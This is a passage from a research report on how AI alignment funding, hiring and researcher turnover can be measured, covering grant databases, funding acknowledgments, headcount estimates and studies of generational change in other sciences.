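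Most databases give each grant a single award date, which doesn't show how spending is spread over a grant that lasts several years. Open Philanthropy twice funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley led by Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records $5.6 million over five years, awarded in August 2016. The renewal, which McAleese describes as $11 million over five years, was awarded in January 2021. Recording the renewal by award date puts $11 million in 2021 and nothing in the next four years, although CHAI could spend an average of $2.2 million a year over the five years.

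This can create a peak unrelated to researchers' income. In an invented example, a funder's other grants grow steadily from $20 million in 2020 to $24 million in 2022.

| Millions of dollars | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other grants (invented) | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Total, with the $11M recorded in 2021 | 20 | 33 | 24 |
| Total, with the $11M spread over five years | 20 | 24.2 | 26.2 |

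Funding peaks in 2021 and falls by 27 percent the next year if grants are counted when they were awarded, but it rises throughout if they are spread over five years. Award dates are more useful for studying when the funder made its commitments, and the spread version is more useful for studying how many researchers had salaries. The spread version is still approximate, because a new centre usually spends less while it is hiring than later, and a five-year commitment may affect people's career plans immediately.

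Funders also revise old entries. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a page from Good Ventures, lists the renewal at $11,955,246, an amount that Open Philanthropy updated in April 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provides most of the money. If the update added funding, a decision from 2024 now appears in the database under 2021. Two analysts who downloaded the database in different years could therefore find different totals for 2021, so each would need to keep a dated copy.

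### Missing grants and late listings

Funding can appear to fall when grants are added to databases late. *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco's compilation of grants from funders associated with effective altruism, first showed a steady decline across all causes since 2022. Jacco had estimated 2025 funding by judging how much of the year each database covered and scaling up. A commenter then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. After adjusting for this and adding other funders, Jacco withdrew the conclusion that total funding was declining.

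Jacco raised the 2024 and 2025 figures to include grants that Open Philanthropy had not yet listed or never would, but could not do the same for earlier years. This correction made the recent figures more accurate but, as Jacco warned, not comparable with the earlier ones. A rise between 2023 and 2024 could come entirely from counting unlisted grants in 2024 but not in 2023.

Coefficient Giving's public grant lists for 2025 may be missing many technical grants in particular. The organization reports making more than 200 technical safety grants that year, but the lists for the two funds that cover AI safety contained only 226 grants of all kinds. Unless almost none of those were for governance or training, the lists left out much of the technical work. The estimate of about $400 million for its AI safety giving comes from the same lists, so it may be too low.

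Some public grants cannot be connected to a person. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, 25 recipients asked for anonymity. Their grants totaled $790,251, about 15 percent of the money paid. An analyst could include these grants in an annual total but could not find out whether the recipients' views had changed before or after the award. Researchers who worry about how a grant will look may also differ from those who don't.

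### Spending inside AI companies

McAleese had to estimate what companies spend on safety. He multiplied the size of each company's safety team by the median salary, then roughly doubled the result to cover benefits, offices, travel and computing. He assumed 5 to 20 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic, and 5 to 15 at Conjecture, a smaller London company. His total estimate was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

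Doubling wages to estimate total spending is a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. Using MIRI's ratio for the companies would lower the central estimate from $32 million to about $26 million, and using Redwood's would raise it to about $53 million. McAleese thought $32 million was probably conservative, because companies such as OpenAI spend far more on computing than Redwood does. In 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, which a calculation based on salaries would leave out.

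The estimate is also badly out of date. It was based on Anthropic having 164 employees in total and on median salaries of $150,000 to $360,000 at the four companies. By March 2026 Coefficient Giving was complaining that people it wanted to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. If companies paid 100 researchers $1 million a year each, the annual cost under McAleese's doubling rule would be $200 million, more than Coefficient Giving's entire technical safety budget for 2025. Companies may therefore have become the largest source of money for alignment research without any grant database showing it.

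This omission affects the prosaic share more than the total. Companies work mainly on their own models, so almost all their alignment spending is prosaic. Suppose that philanthropists split $80 million equally between prosaic research and agent foundations every year, while companies' prosaic spending rises from $20 million to $200 million. The grant records would show a constant prosaic share of 50 percent, but the true share would rise from 60 to 86 percent.

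Even with access to a company's accounts, there would be no single correct figure for its alignment spending, because human-feedback training is an alignment method that also makes a chatbot more useful to paying customers. If all of that work counts as alignment research, alignment funding would rise hugely with the launch of ChatGPT. If only the safety team's budget counts, the increase would be smaller and could begin earlier or later. McAleese used the narrower definition.

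Spending on university research is almost as hard to estimate. McAleese's model gives between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on whether it includes academics outside effective altruism whose work on related subjects might help. He settled on $1 million in a normal year and $11 million in 2023, when the National Science Foundation's programme began. Most of the academic groups he lists probably depend on philanthropic funding that he had already counted.

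### Sorting grants by agenda

Tracking how funding shifted toward prosaic research would require someone to label every grant as prosaic, agent foundations, neither or unclear. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the funder's database, has five fields that could be used for labelling: title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. The 47 grants from 2022 show how much the titles help.

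| What the title indicates | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on current machine-learning methods | 8 | $16.1M | 22% |
| General support, with no topic | 8 | $20.4M | 28% |
| Governance, or trends in AI | 10 | $24.4M | 34% |
| Training, facilities, individuals and other purposes | 21 | $11.3M | 16% |

No grant title clearly refers to agent foundations. About 90 percent of the money in the top row comes from a single entry, $14.5 million in April 2022 for "AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems". This entry shows that the field's largest philanthropic funder was paying for explicitly prosaic work on a large scale seven months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have caused that decision. It does not show when the funder began to favour such work, or whether the recipients already favoured it.

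General support grants are harder to label. Redwood Research received $10.7 million in general support in August 2022, and counting that grant as prosaic because Redwood ran experiments on neural networks would raise the prosaic share from 22 to 37 percent. If every grant outside governance and trends supported prosaic research, the share would be 66 percent. An analyst relying on titles alone could therefore show that the share had risen by a later year only if more than 66 percent of that year's money went to grants with clearly prosaic titles.

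Ten awards from July to October 2024 in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* total $11.1 million. One is for interpretability ($0.7 million) and four are for benchmarks ($3.8 million), so the clearly prosaic share is 7 percent without benchmarks or 41 percent with them. Just over half the money is general support for two organisations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Talos Network. Both work on policy, but a coder would need to know that already to classify the grants.

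Focus areas are an incomplete guide to which grants supported AI safety. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator teaches the machine-learning skills needed for technical alignment jobs, but Open Philanthropy filed a grant of about $1 million to it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" rather than AI risk. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". An analyst who selected only the AI-risk category would miss both. This matters because training programmes may influence what newcomers believe more than research grants influence established researchers.

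The research that a training grant ends up supporting can also take years to become clear. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a mentoring programme. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes about 100 at a time. Open Philanthropy says that because the field was so small, it mainly supported training programmes and new research centres in those years and let them explore different approaches. Classifying the 2019 grant by what MATS scholars study today would make Open Philanthropy look more committed to prosaic research than it was at the time.

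Theoretical research is not always agent foundations research. Open Philanthropy lists a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. This work is theoretical, but it could concern either agents in general or the limits of today's neural networks. The coder would have to read the proposal or the resulting work to classify the grant.

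Governance grants are easier to separate, because Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists those that staff made at least partly for their effect on governance. The list therefore includes some grants that also paid for technical work, and it would need updating, but it gives the funder's reasons, which a grant's title usually does not.

The number of grants is manageable. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gives a total of more than 320 grants and $450 million. Two coders spending 15 minutes each on every grant would need about 160 hours altogether. They would have to remove money that one fund had passed to another, and report the prosaic share as a range to reflect the unclear cases.

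Researchers would also need a rule for dividing general support grants between prosaic and other alignment research. Dividing each grant according to the papers the organisation published afterwards would make the money series follow the output series by construction, so comparing their timing would be meaningless. Using the organisation's work from the year before the award would avoid this problem, but it would miss grants intended to support a change of direction.

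## Funding acknowledgments

Many grants are for general support, so a grant database cannot show what research they paid for. A funding acknowledgment names who paid for a particular paper, and anyone can check that paper's topic. The acknowledgments in AI safety papers at the large machine-learning conferences suggest that the field's own funders paid directly for only a small part of the recent growth. It is harder to establish whether their money caused more of that growth indirectly, because this would require following individual researchers before and after they received a grant.

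### Linking papers to funders

An analyst first needs the final text of each paper, because the large machine-learning conferences review submissions anonymously and authors usually leave acknowledgments out until their work is accepted. Even then, funding information can appear in several places. In *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016) read 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011 and found funding information in acknowledgments, separate funding sections, footnotes and conflict-of-interest statements. In one paper, only the disclosure statement named the company that had paid for the research.

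The next step is to match different names for the same funder. The credit line in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives one funder's old and new names together, as "OpenPhil Coefficient Giving". A search for only "Open Philanthropy" would make credits to the field's largest philanthropic funder appear to stop after 2025. Abbreviations cause the opposite error, where different organizations are treated as one. "FLI" can mean the Future of Life Institute or the Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut, which studies animal health in Germany.

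Automatic matching of funder names to organisations works best for large funders. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) grouped near-identical spellings, then compared each group with a register of organisations, first by exact match, then by names contained in one another, then by acronym. It matched almost every spelling that occurred at least 1,000 times, but only about a quarter of those that occurred fewer than ten times. Funders that specialise in AI safety are small by the standards of science as a whole, so a general database is likely to miss many of their grants. A hand-made list of safety funders avoids this problem but misses any funder not on it.

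Finally, someone has to check whether each match refers to funding. Leike thanked Open Philanthropy staff for comments on his 2022 essay, and a search for the funder's name could count such thanks as a grant. Grassano and colleagues counted an organisation as a funder only when they could reasonably infer that its support was financial, and they did not assume that an author's employer had paid for the research. Language models can do this checking faster, but in early experiments Dalsgaard and colleagues found that the models tended to confuse organisations or give confident but wrong answers about whether two names matched.

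### Who paid for the new conference papers

The team that classified safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR also searched the full texts of about 2,300 of them for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then labelled each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. About 600 papers (26 percent) had a verified link of some kind. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. At most 6 percent of the papers credited any of these three funders.

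The share of papers with a known link fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16 percent) in 2026. Nine papers are too few to show what was typical in 2019, but this hardly affects the calculation of where the field's growth came from. Papers with a known link increased by 145 and those without one by 800, which is 85 percent of the total increase. The team estimated that it had missed around 10 percent of affiliations. Even if it had missed half of all links in 2026, the true number would be 300, less than a third of that year's papers.

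This is fairly strong evidence that grants from the field's own philanthropists did not directly pay for most of the growth, but much weaker evidence that they did not cause it, partly because the list leaves out many sources of money. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined funding data for 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 36 percent of papers at ICLR and ICML listed a public or nonprofit funder and 53 percent listed no funder. A safety paper that listed only a national science agency could therefore count as unlinked. Some of that public money may have come from a philanthropist, since Open Philanthropy contributed to the US National Science Foundation's safety programme.

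Company researchers also rarely thank their employer for paying their salaries, so company money shows up mainly in their affiliations. Gnewuch and Ruas found industry funding in the acknowledgments of 11 percent of papers on language processing. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) reports that 20 percent of papers at ACL, a leading conference in that field, had an industry affiliation in 2019–2021, up from 5 percent in 2013–2015. The two studies cover different papers, but the higher affiliation rate suggests that acknowledgments miss much of the industry's involvement.

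However, affiliations can exaggerate that involvement. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), 28 percent of language-processing papers had at least one industry author, but fewer than 3 percent had only industry authors. In the three-conference data, Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 safety papers and led 42 of them. Universities also pay many authors' salaries without appearing in the acknowledgments. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI research, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety articles.

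Philanthropists can also influence researchers they don't fund. A grant might produce a benchmark or training course that hundreds of people use, or a paper that leads others to take up its topic. Gnewuch and Ruas note that companies can support research with models, data, computing power and expertise as well as money. If the few linked papers in 2019 inspired many of the later unlinked ones, philanthropy would have started the growth while funding little of it. An analyst could test this by checking whether the unlinked papers cite earlier linked work unusually often, although researchers also cite papers that didn't affect their choice of topic.

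A funding acknowledgment can also overstate a funder's influence. Grassano and colleagues found that funded cancer papers had an average of 3.3 funders, and some of those papers would presumably have appeared without one of their grants.

### Funding after a sudden event

Funding acknowledgments can become less common when researchers respond to a sudden event. In *Funding Covid-19 research*, Mugabushaka, van Eck and Waltman (2022) found that the share of coronavirus papers with funding data fell sharply in 2020 in three databases. They suggest that many researchers started work immediately, without first applying for grants.

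If ChatGPT had the same effect on alignment, the first new safety papers should rarely credit new grants, and such credits should become more common a year or two later. If money came first, the new papers should credit those grants from the beginning. The fall in the linked share between 2019 and 2026 fits the first pattern better, but comparing two distant years cannot show when the fall happened. Yearly shares from 2022 to 2025 would be more useful, especially if they counted only acknowledgments and not affiliations.

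Acknowledgments alone don't show when funding was awarded. A paper from 2026 might credit a five-year grant awarded in 2021, so the analyst would have to look up the grant in the funder's database.

### Error rates in other sciences

Nobody appears to have published a full check of acknowledgment data for alignment papers, but researchers have tested the large databases on papers about other subjects. They usually report recall, the share of real funding information that a database contains, and precision, the share of its entries that are correct. In the table, Grassano and colleagues' figures are for detecting whether a paper had any funder, while Dalsgaard and colleagues' are for identifying each funder, which is harder.

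| Database | Study | What the test counted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Grassano and colleagues | Funded papers | 93% | 94% |
| MEDLINE/PubMed | Grassano and colleagues | Funded papers | 42% | 96% |
| Web of Science | Dalsgaard and colleagues | Individual funders | 73% | 96% |
| OpenAlex | Dalsgaard and colleagues | Individual funders | 64% | 95% |
| Dimensions | Dalsgaard and colleagues | Individual funders | 60% | 86% |

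Dalsgaard and colleagues checked 250 papers by hand for Web of Science and about 100 for each of the other two databases. Web of Science listed every funder correctly for only 54 percent of papers. Grassano and colleagues found that among cancer papers that Web of Science correctly identified as funded, its list of funders was wrong for 32 percent, more often because it included too many funders than too few. In one paper, the authors wrote that their study "was not funded" and then disclosed other money that their institutions had received. Web of Science listed every organisation that had provided that money as a funder of the study.

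Errors in funding data can be concentrated in one kind of funder. Mugabushaka and colleagues examined 25 Covid-19 papers for which the Scopus database listed a company as a funder, and found that the company had funded only 5 of them. The other 20 mentioned the company in a conflict-of-interest statement. Gnewuch and Ruas also used Scopus, so their figures for industry funding could have similar errors, although such statements are probably less common in machine learning than in medicine.

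Authors sometimes leave funders out as well. Grassano and colleagues emailed authors of cancer papers that named no funder, and estimated from 77 replies that fewer than 3 percent of all the papers had outside funding that their authors had not mentioned anywhere. Studies that start from a funder's grants find more omissions. Grassano and colleagues cite one in which researchers with grants from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council credited it in 75 percent of their papers. Both results can be right, because some authors credit one funder and forget another. The Australian figure is more relevant to measuring one philanthropist's influence.

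Better record-keeping can also look like growth in funding. Web of Science began recording funding data in August 2008, and *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023) uses only records from 2009 on. Dalsgaard and colleagues report that the share of newly published papers with funding information in the database rose from 5 percent in 2005 to more than 50 percent in 2021. Anyone using such a database to study alignment would need to compare safety papers with other machine-learning papers from the same year.

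### Following researchers before and after a grant

A more direct test of whether money changed research topics would compare each grantee's work before and after their first grant. The analyst would take grantees' names from grant databases because, as Grassano and colleagues point out, acknowledgments rarely show which of a paper's authors a funder supported. The analyst would then match each grantee with researchers who had no grant but had a similar mix of topics, number of publications and career stage. Coders who did not know who had received grants would label everyone's papers and Forum posts as prosaic or not.

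The estimated effect is the change among grantees minus the change in the comparison group:

Effect = (grantees after − grantees before) − (others after − others before)

In an invented example, prosaic work rises from 50 to 70 percent of grantees' output and from 50 to 60 percent of non-grantees' output. The estimated effect of the grants is 10 percentage points, which is the grantees' 20-point rise minus the non-grantees' 10-point rise.

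To allow for anticipation and publication delays, the "before" period should end when the researcher starts preparing an application, and the "after" period should begin a year or more after the award. Grants the analyst doesn't know about can also shrink the estimated effect. If the true effect were 20 points but a fifth of the comparison group had received similar unrecorded grants, the estimate would fall to 16.

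The sample would probably be small, since most authors in the conference data have only one paper. The analyst would also learn little about people whose first grant brought them into the field, because they have no earlier alignment work to compare. Suppose the analyst found 100 grantees and 100 comparable researchers, and individual changes in prosaic share had a standard deviation of 40 points. The margin of error would be 1.96 × 40 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 11 points, so the analyst could not distinguish the 10-point effect above from noise.

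### Funders choose people already on the topic

A funder that wants more interpretability research will usually support people who are good at interpretability, most of whom already work on it. Suppose 80 percent of grantees' papers were on prosaic topics before the grants, compared with 50 percent across the field. Papers that acknowledge the funder would then be much more likely than other papers to be on prosaic topics, even if the grants had no effect on what anyone wrote about.

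Comparing the same people before and after the grant removes this error if their interests were stable, because 80 percent before and 80 percent after gives a change of zero. But funders may also pick people who are already moving towards a topic. The figures here are invented.

| Prosaic share of output | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 30% | 50% | 70% |
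| Unfunded researchers with steady interests | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Unfunded researchers already changing topic | 30% | 50% | 70% |

An analyst who matched people only on the year before the grant could choose the researchers with steady interests as the comparison group and estimate an effect of 20 points. Matching on both earlier years would select the researchers who were already changing topic, and the estimated effect would be zero.

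However, matching on earlier changes can also understate the influence of money. Some researchers may have moved towards prosaic work because they had heard that funders wanted it. If only some of them won grants, comparing them with those who did not would hide this influence, since both groups would have changed topic for money. Their publication records would look the same as those of people who changed topic out of conviction. Drafts and project notes from before the funder announced its interest could help to tell these cases apart.

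Unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison group than researchers who never applied, because they, like the grantees, wanted to do the work they proposed. Those who narrowly missed out would be the most similar to the grantees. The best evidence would come from a funder that chose at random among applications it considered about equally good. Any of these comparisons would need the funder's private records of applications and scores.

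The analyst should also record whether people are still doing alignment research. If grantees and unsuccessful applicants both stay entirely prosaic, but 80 percent of grantees are still publishing three years later compared with 40 percent of the others, the grants have made the field more prosaic by keeping prosaic researchers in it, even though they changed no one's topic.

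## Jobs, hiring and turnover

The number of people working full-time on technical AI safety roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to about 600. Both estimates come from Stephen McAleese, who also compiled the overview of funding. They are reasonable evidence that hiring was fast, but poor evidence of when it accelerated, because his figures for individual years depend heavily on an assumption about how organisations grow. Growth this fast can also change a field's average view a great deal, because half of its members are new.

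### The headcounts

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese listed organisations that do technical safety research, the year each one began, and its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of part-time work. He reports 70 organisations, but his table has 69 after he removed a duplicate. Three of them closed in 2024, and the other 66 have 604 FTEs.

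| Category | Active organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 14 | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Ten smaller categories | 13 | 52 |

Agent foundations has about 1 percent of the FTEs. Theory would account for only 10 percent even if everyone in the ten smaller categories did theoretical work, and not everyone does. The miscellaneous category is mostly experimental research, such as scalable oversight and robustness. But McAleese gave each organisation a single category, so the table leaves out any theorists at mainly experimental organisations.

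McAleese's headcounts are rough estimates. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese estimated 30. A researcher at CHAI put its technical staff at about 18, while he estimated 10. He counted teams that work on safety full-time, and acknowledged that companies may have many other employees who do some safety work.

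The doubling is uncertain. McAleese's 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and students, whereas his 2025 total covers only organisations. The listed organisations had about 200 people in 2022, so organisational staff may have tripled. But his 2025 count also includes organisations he had missed in 2022, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which began in 2018 and has 20 FTEs.

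Organisations can also change what they do. MIRI appears in the technical table as closing in 2024, and in McAleese's separate table of policy and advocacy organisations as starting that year.

### Why hiring appears too early

McAleese graphed the field's full-time-equivalent staff since 2010 by using each organisation's 2025 size for every year since it began. The graph therefore shows Anthropic with 40 safety staff in 2021, although his own count in 2022 was 15, and DeepMind with 30 in 2010. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the graph. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high because he had assumed constant sizes.

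His 2022 model assumed instead that each organisation began with one person and grew by the same amount every year. For an organisation that began in year f and has N people in 2025, this gives:

Size in year t = 1 + (N − 1) × (t − f) / (2025 − f)

The two assumptions give very different histories for the 66 still-active organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Both columns use the present size of organisations that began in 2025.

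| Year | FTEs, constant size | FTEs, steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 134 | 63 |
| 2021 | 244 | 86 |
| 2022 | 361 | 139 |
| 2023 | 497 | 223 |
| 2024 | 580 | 375 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

If sizes are constant, the field passes half of its 2025 total in 2022 and grows most in 2023. If they grow steadily, it passes the halfway point in 2024 and is still accelerating in 2025. Under the first assumption, much of the hiring came before ChatGPT and well before safety papers multiplied at the 2024 conferences. Under the second, most of it came after ChatGPT, and hiring and papers rose together.

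McAleese's 2022 count is a partial check on the two assumptions, constant size and steady growth. The 17 organisations that appear in both counts and were still active in 2025 had about 167 FTEs in 2022. Constant size would give 218 and steady growth 87, so the count falls between the two, somewhat closer to constant size. These organisations had apparently hired quickly at first and then slowed down, and a few had shrunk. The estimate for OpenAI, for example, fell from 20 to 15, which fits neither assumption. But the 2022 figures were also guesses, with a range of 5 to 40 for Anthropic.

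The founding dates are more informative about timing, because they do not depend on how fast anyone hired afterwards.

| Year | Organisations that began |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 5 |
| 2016 | 5 |
| 2017 | 1 |
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 0 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 9 |
| 2022 | 14 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 |

Twenty-three organisations began in 2021 and 2022, compared with six in the previous four years. Only one of the 23, Dovetail Research, is in the agent foundations category. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of them must have started earlier. This is fairly good evidence that jobs in prosaic research had begun to multiply before ChatGPT, and it is consistent with the $14.5 million that Open Philanthropy committed to alignment work on deep learning in April 2022.

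McAleese compiled the list in 2025, however, when organisations that had already closed were harder to find. Encultured AI had two people in his 2022 count but is missing from the 2025 table. Leaving out closed organisations understates how many started in earlier years and so exaggerates the later rise. Some dates are also slightly wrong. The 2025 table has a Prague research group starting in 2023, but the group had two people in the 2022 count.

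McAleese applied each organisation's present topic, like its present size, to its whole history. OpenAI's 15 people therefore appear under language-model safety from 2016, two years before the company released its first GPT model. The share of agent foundations in earlier years is particularly unreliable. In 2015 the constant-size method gives it 10 of 56 FTEs, or 18 percent. Without DeepMind's 30, most of whom were probably hired later, its share would be 38 percent. The measured turn away from theory could therefore be steep or gentle, depending on how many safety staff DeepMind had that year.

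### What dated staff lists would add

An analyst could replace these assumptions with records made at the time. Many nonprofits and university groups list their staff on a web page, and internet archives keep dated copies. Recording the names and roles listed each January and July would date most arrivals and departures to within six months. Companies rarely publish such lists, so the analyst would have to rely on the affiliations listed on papers and the career histories people post themselves. Those sources would date company researchers' arrivals less precisely and would miss people who never publish.

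Job advertisements would give an earlier date than staff lists. Suppose a company advertises a post in January, makes an offer in April, and the new researcher starts in July and appears on a staff list in August. A series based on staff lists would be seven months behind the advertisement. As with a call for grant proposals, the date of the advertisement is better for testing whether the prospect of a job influenced anyone.

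Training programmes could provide another dated series, since each cohort has a start date and coders could label its projects the same way as papers and Forum posts. Comparing accepted projects with all applications would help separate what newcomers wanted to study from what mentors and funders had room for.

Even accurate staff lists will measure research effort less well as AI agents do more of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiment with AI agents that research ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model, checked the scores and repeated the process. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each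 devising a method, together covering seven of the ten kinds.

On all seven, the agents' best method improved safety scores more than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than seven hours of a researcher's time, not counting the computing power to train the models.

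An FTE count would omit all of this work. The agents need a problem with a score they can improve, which so far has mostly meant a measurable fault in an existing model, so leaving them out would understate prosaic research in particular.

### Changed minds and changed people

Named staff lists would also show who stayed in the field, who left and who joined. With a survey of the same people's beliefs, an analyst could work out how much of a change in the average belief came from turnover.

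Let s₀ and s₁ be the average credence in prosaic alignment, before and after, among people who stayed. Let l₀ be the average among those who left, measured before they went, and e₁ the average among newcomers, measured after they arrived. If the people who left made up a share q of the old field, its average was (1 − q)s₀ + ql₀. If newcomers make up a share p of the new field, its average is (1 − p)s₁ + pe₁. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives:

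Change in average = (s₁ − s₀) + p(e₁ − s₁) + q(s₀ − l₀)

The change among people who stayed is s₁ − s₀. Entry adds p(e₁ − s₁), which is positive when newcomers are keener on prosaic work than those who stayed. Exit adds q(s₀ − l₀), which is positive when those who left were less keen than those who stayed. The same formula works for the share of people who favour prosaic work, which is simpler to illustrate.

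The following cases are invented, but their field sizes match McAleese's totals. In each case, the field grows from 300 people to 600. Half of the original 300 initially favour prosaic work, as do 90% of newcomers. The middle columns are in percentage points.

| What happens | Change among stayers | Entry | Exit | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people join and nobody changes their mind | 0 | +20 | 0 | 70% |
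| 60 people who oppose prosaic work leave, 360 join, and nobody changes their mind | 0 | +16.5 | +12.5 | 79% |
| 300 people join, and support among the original 300 rises to 70% | +20 | +10 | 0 | 80% |

In the first case, the share of researchers favouring prosaic work rises from 50 to 70 percent without anyone changing their mind. In the second, losing 60 opponents raises support among the remaining researchers to 62.5 percent before any newcomers arrive.

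The third case is harder to interpret. The formula attributes 20 of the 30 points to changed minds and 10 to entry. But entry alone would have raised the share by 20 points, as in the first case, and changed minds alone would also have raised it by 20. The two effects overlap by 10 points because newcomers raise the share less once existing researchers have moved towards their view. An analyst could therefore attribute either one third or two thirds of the rise to turnover, and should report both figures.

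The share of newcomers in the real field has probably been large enough for turnover to matter. About 60 percent of AE Studio's respondents in early 2024 had been in the field for less than two years. If that was typical, every 10-point difference in beliefs between newcomers and existing researchers would have moved the average by 6 points. Similarly, if the field grew at McAleese's rate of 21 percent a year and nobody left, half its members would have joined within the previous 3.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.21). Nobody appears to have measured newcomers' beliefs separately from those of existing researchers at several dates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

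A large entry effect would not rule out the evidence-first explanation, because newcomers may have changed their minds before they joined. A machine-learning researcher who dismissed alignment in 2021, became convinced by GPT-4 in 2023 and then took a safety job would count entirely as entry. If a company instead hires only people who already favour its methods, its spending changes the field's average view without persuading any of them. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence of what newcomers believed before they applied.

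### Age and replacement in other sciences

The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific ideas gain acceptance mainly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with the ideas. This is a strong version of the turnover explanation, and researchers have tested it in sciences with much longer records than alignment.

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) studied how British scientists received Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published in 1859, and found only weak support for Planck's claim. The few who still rejected the theory after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But for most scientists, age in 1859 was unrelated to how soon they accepted it. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes an analysis of the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869 that found no effect of age. It also reports a study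 in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones.

These studies give some support to the view that evidence can persuade established researchers. Darwin's argument was new in 1859, so a working scientist who accepted it in the following decade had made up their mind as an adult, usually after training in other views. But the studies follow only people who were already scientists at the start. A similar study of alignment would show whether the researchers of 2022 changed their views, but it would leave out anyone who joined later, perhaps half of the field in 2025.

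Age may affect what people work on more than which ideas they accept. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on recent ideas. Teams with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to try new ideas. Alignment training programmes create similar pairs, so funding these programmes might change the field's output before most established researchers change their views.

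Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested replacement more directly. From 12,935 elite life scientists, they selected 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death, they used a program to find other papers on closely related subjects. Each set of related papers counted as a small subfield, giving 3,076 in all. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around scientists who were still alive, matching on the scientist's age and the original paper's journal, year and citations.

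They then compared how publication changed in the two groups, leaving out the dead scientists' own papers. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Within five years the rise had fully offset the fall. Publication trends in the two groups were similar before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the difference.

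Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though many had established themselves elsewhere. They kept to the subfield's main topics but drew on ideas from outside it. Their work was also unusually influential. The number of papers among the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the less-cited half hardly changed.

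Leading scientists had apparently discouraged outsiders more through their reputations than through control of money. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three had edited journals. Their collaborators may have had more control. In the most eminent scientists' subfields, publication by outsiders rose by about 19 percent where collaborators held a relatively small share of NIH funding, and by 9 percent where they held a larger share. The difference could be due to chance.

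Grants moved in the same direction as papers. After a death, NIH awards linked to non-collaborators' work rose by about 12 percent, and those linked to collaborators' work fell by about 23 percent. But Azoulay and colleagues identified the awards through funding acknowledgments in the subfield's papers, and often had to estimate the award year. Their data also left out awards that led to no paper in the subfield, so we cannot tell from these results whether money or research moved first.

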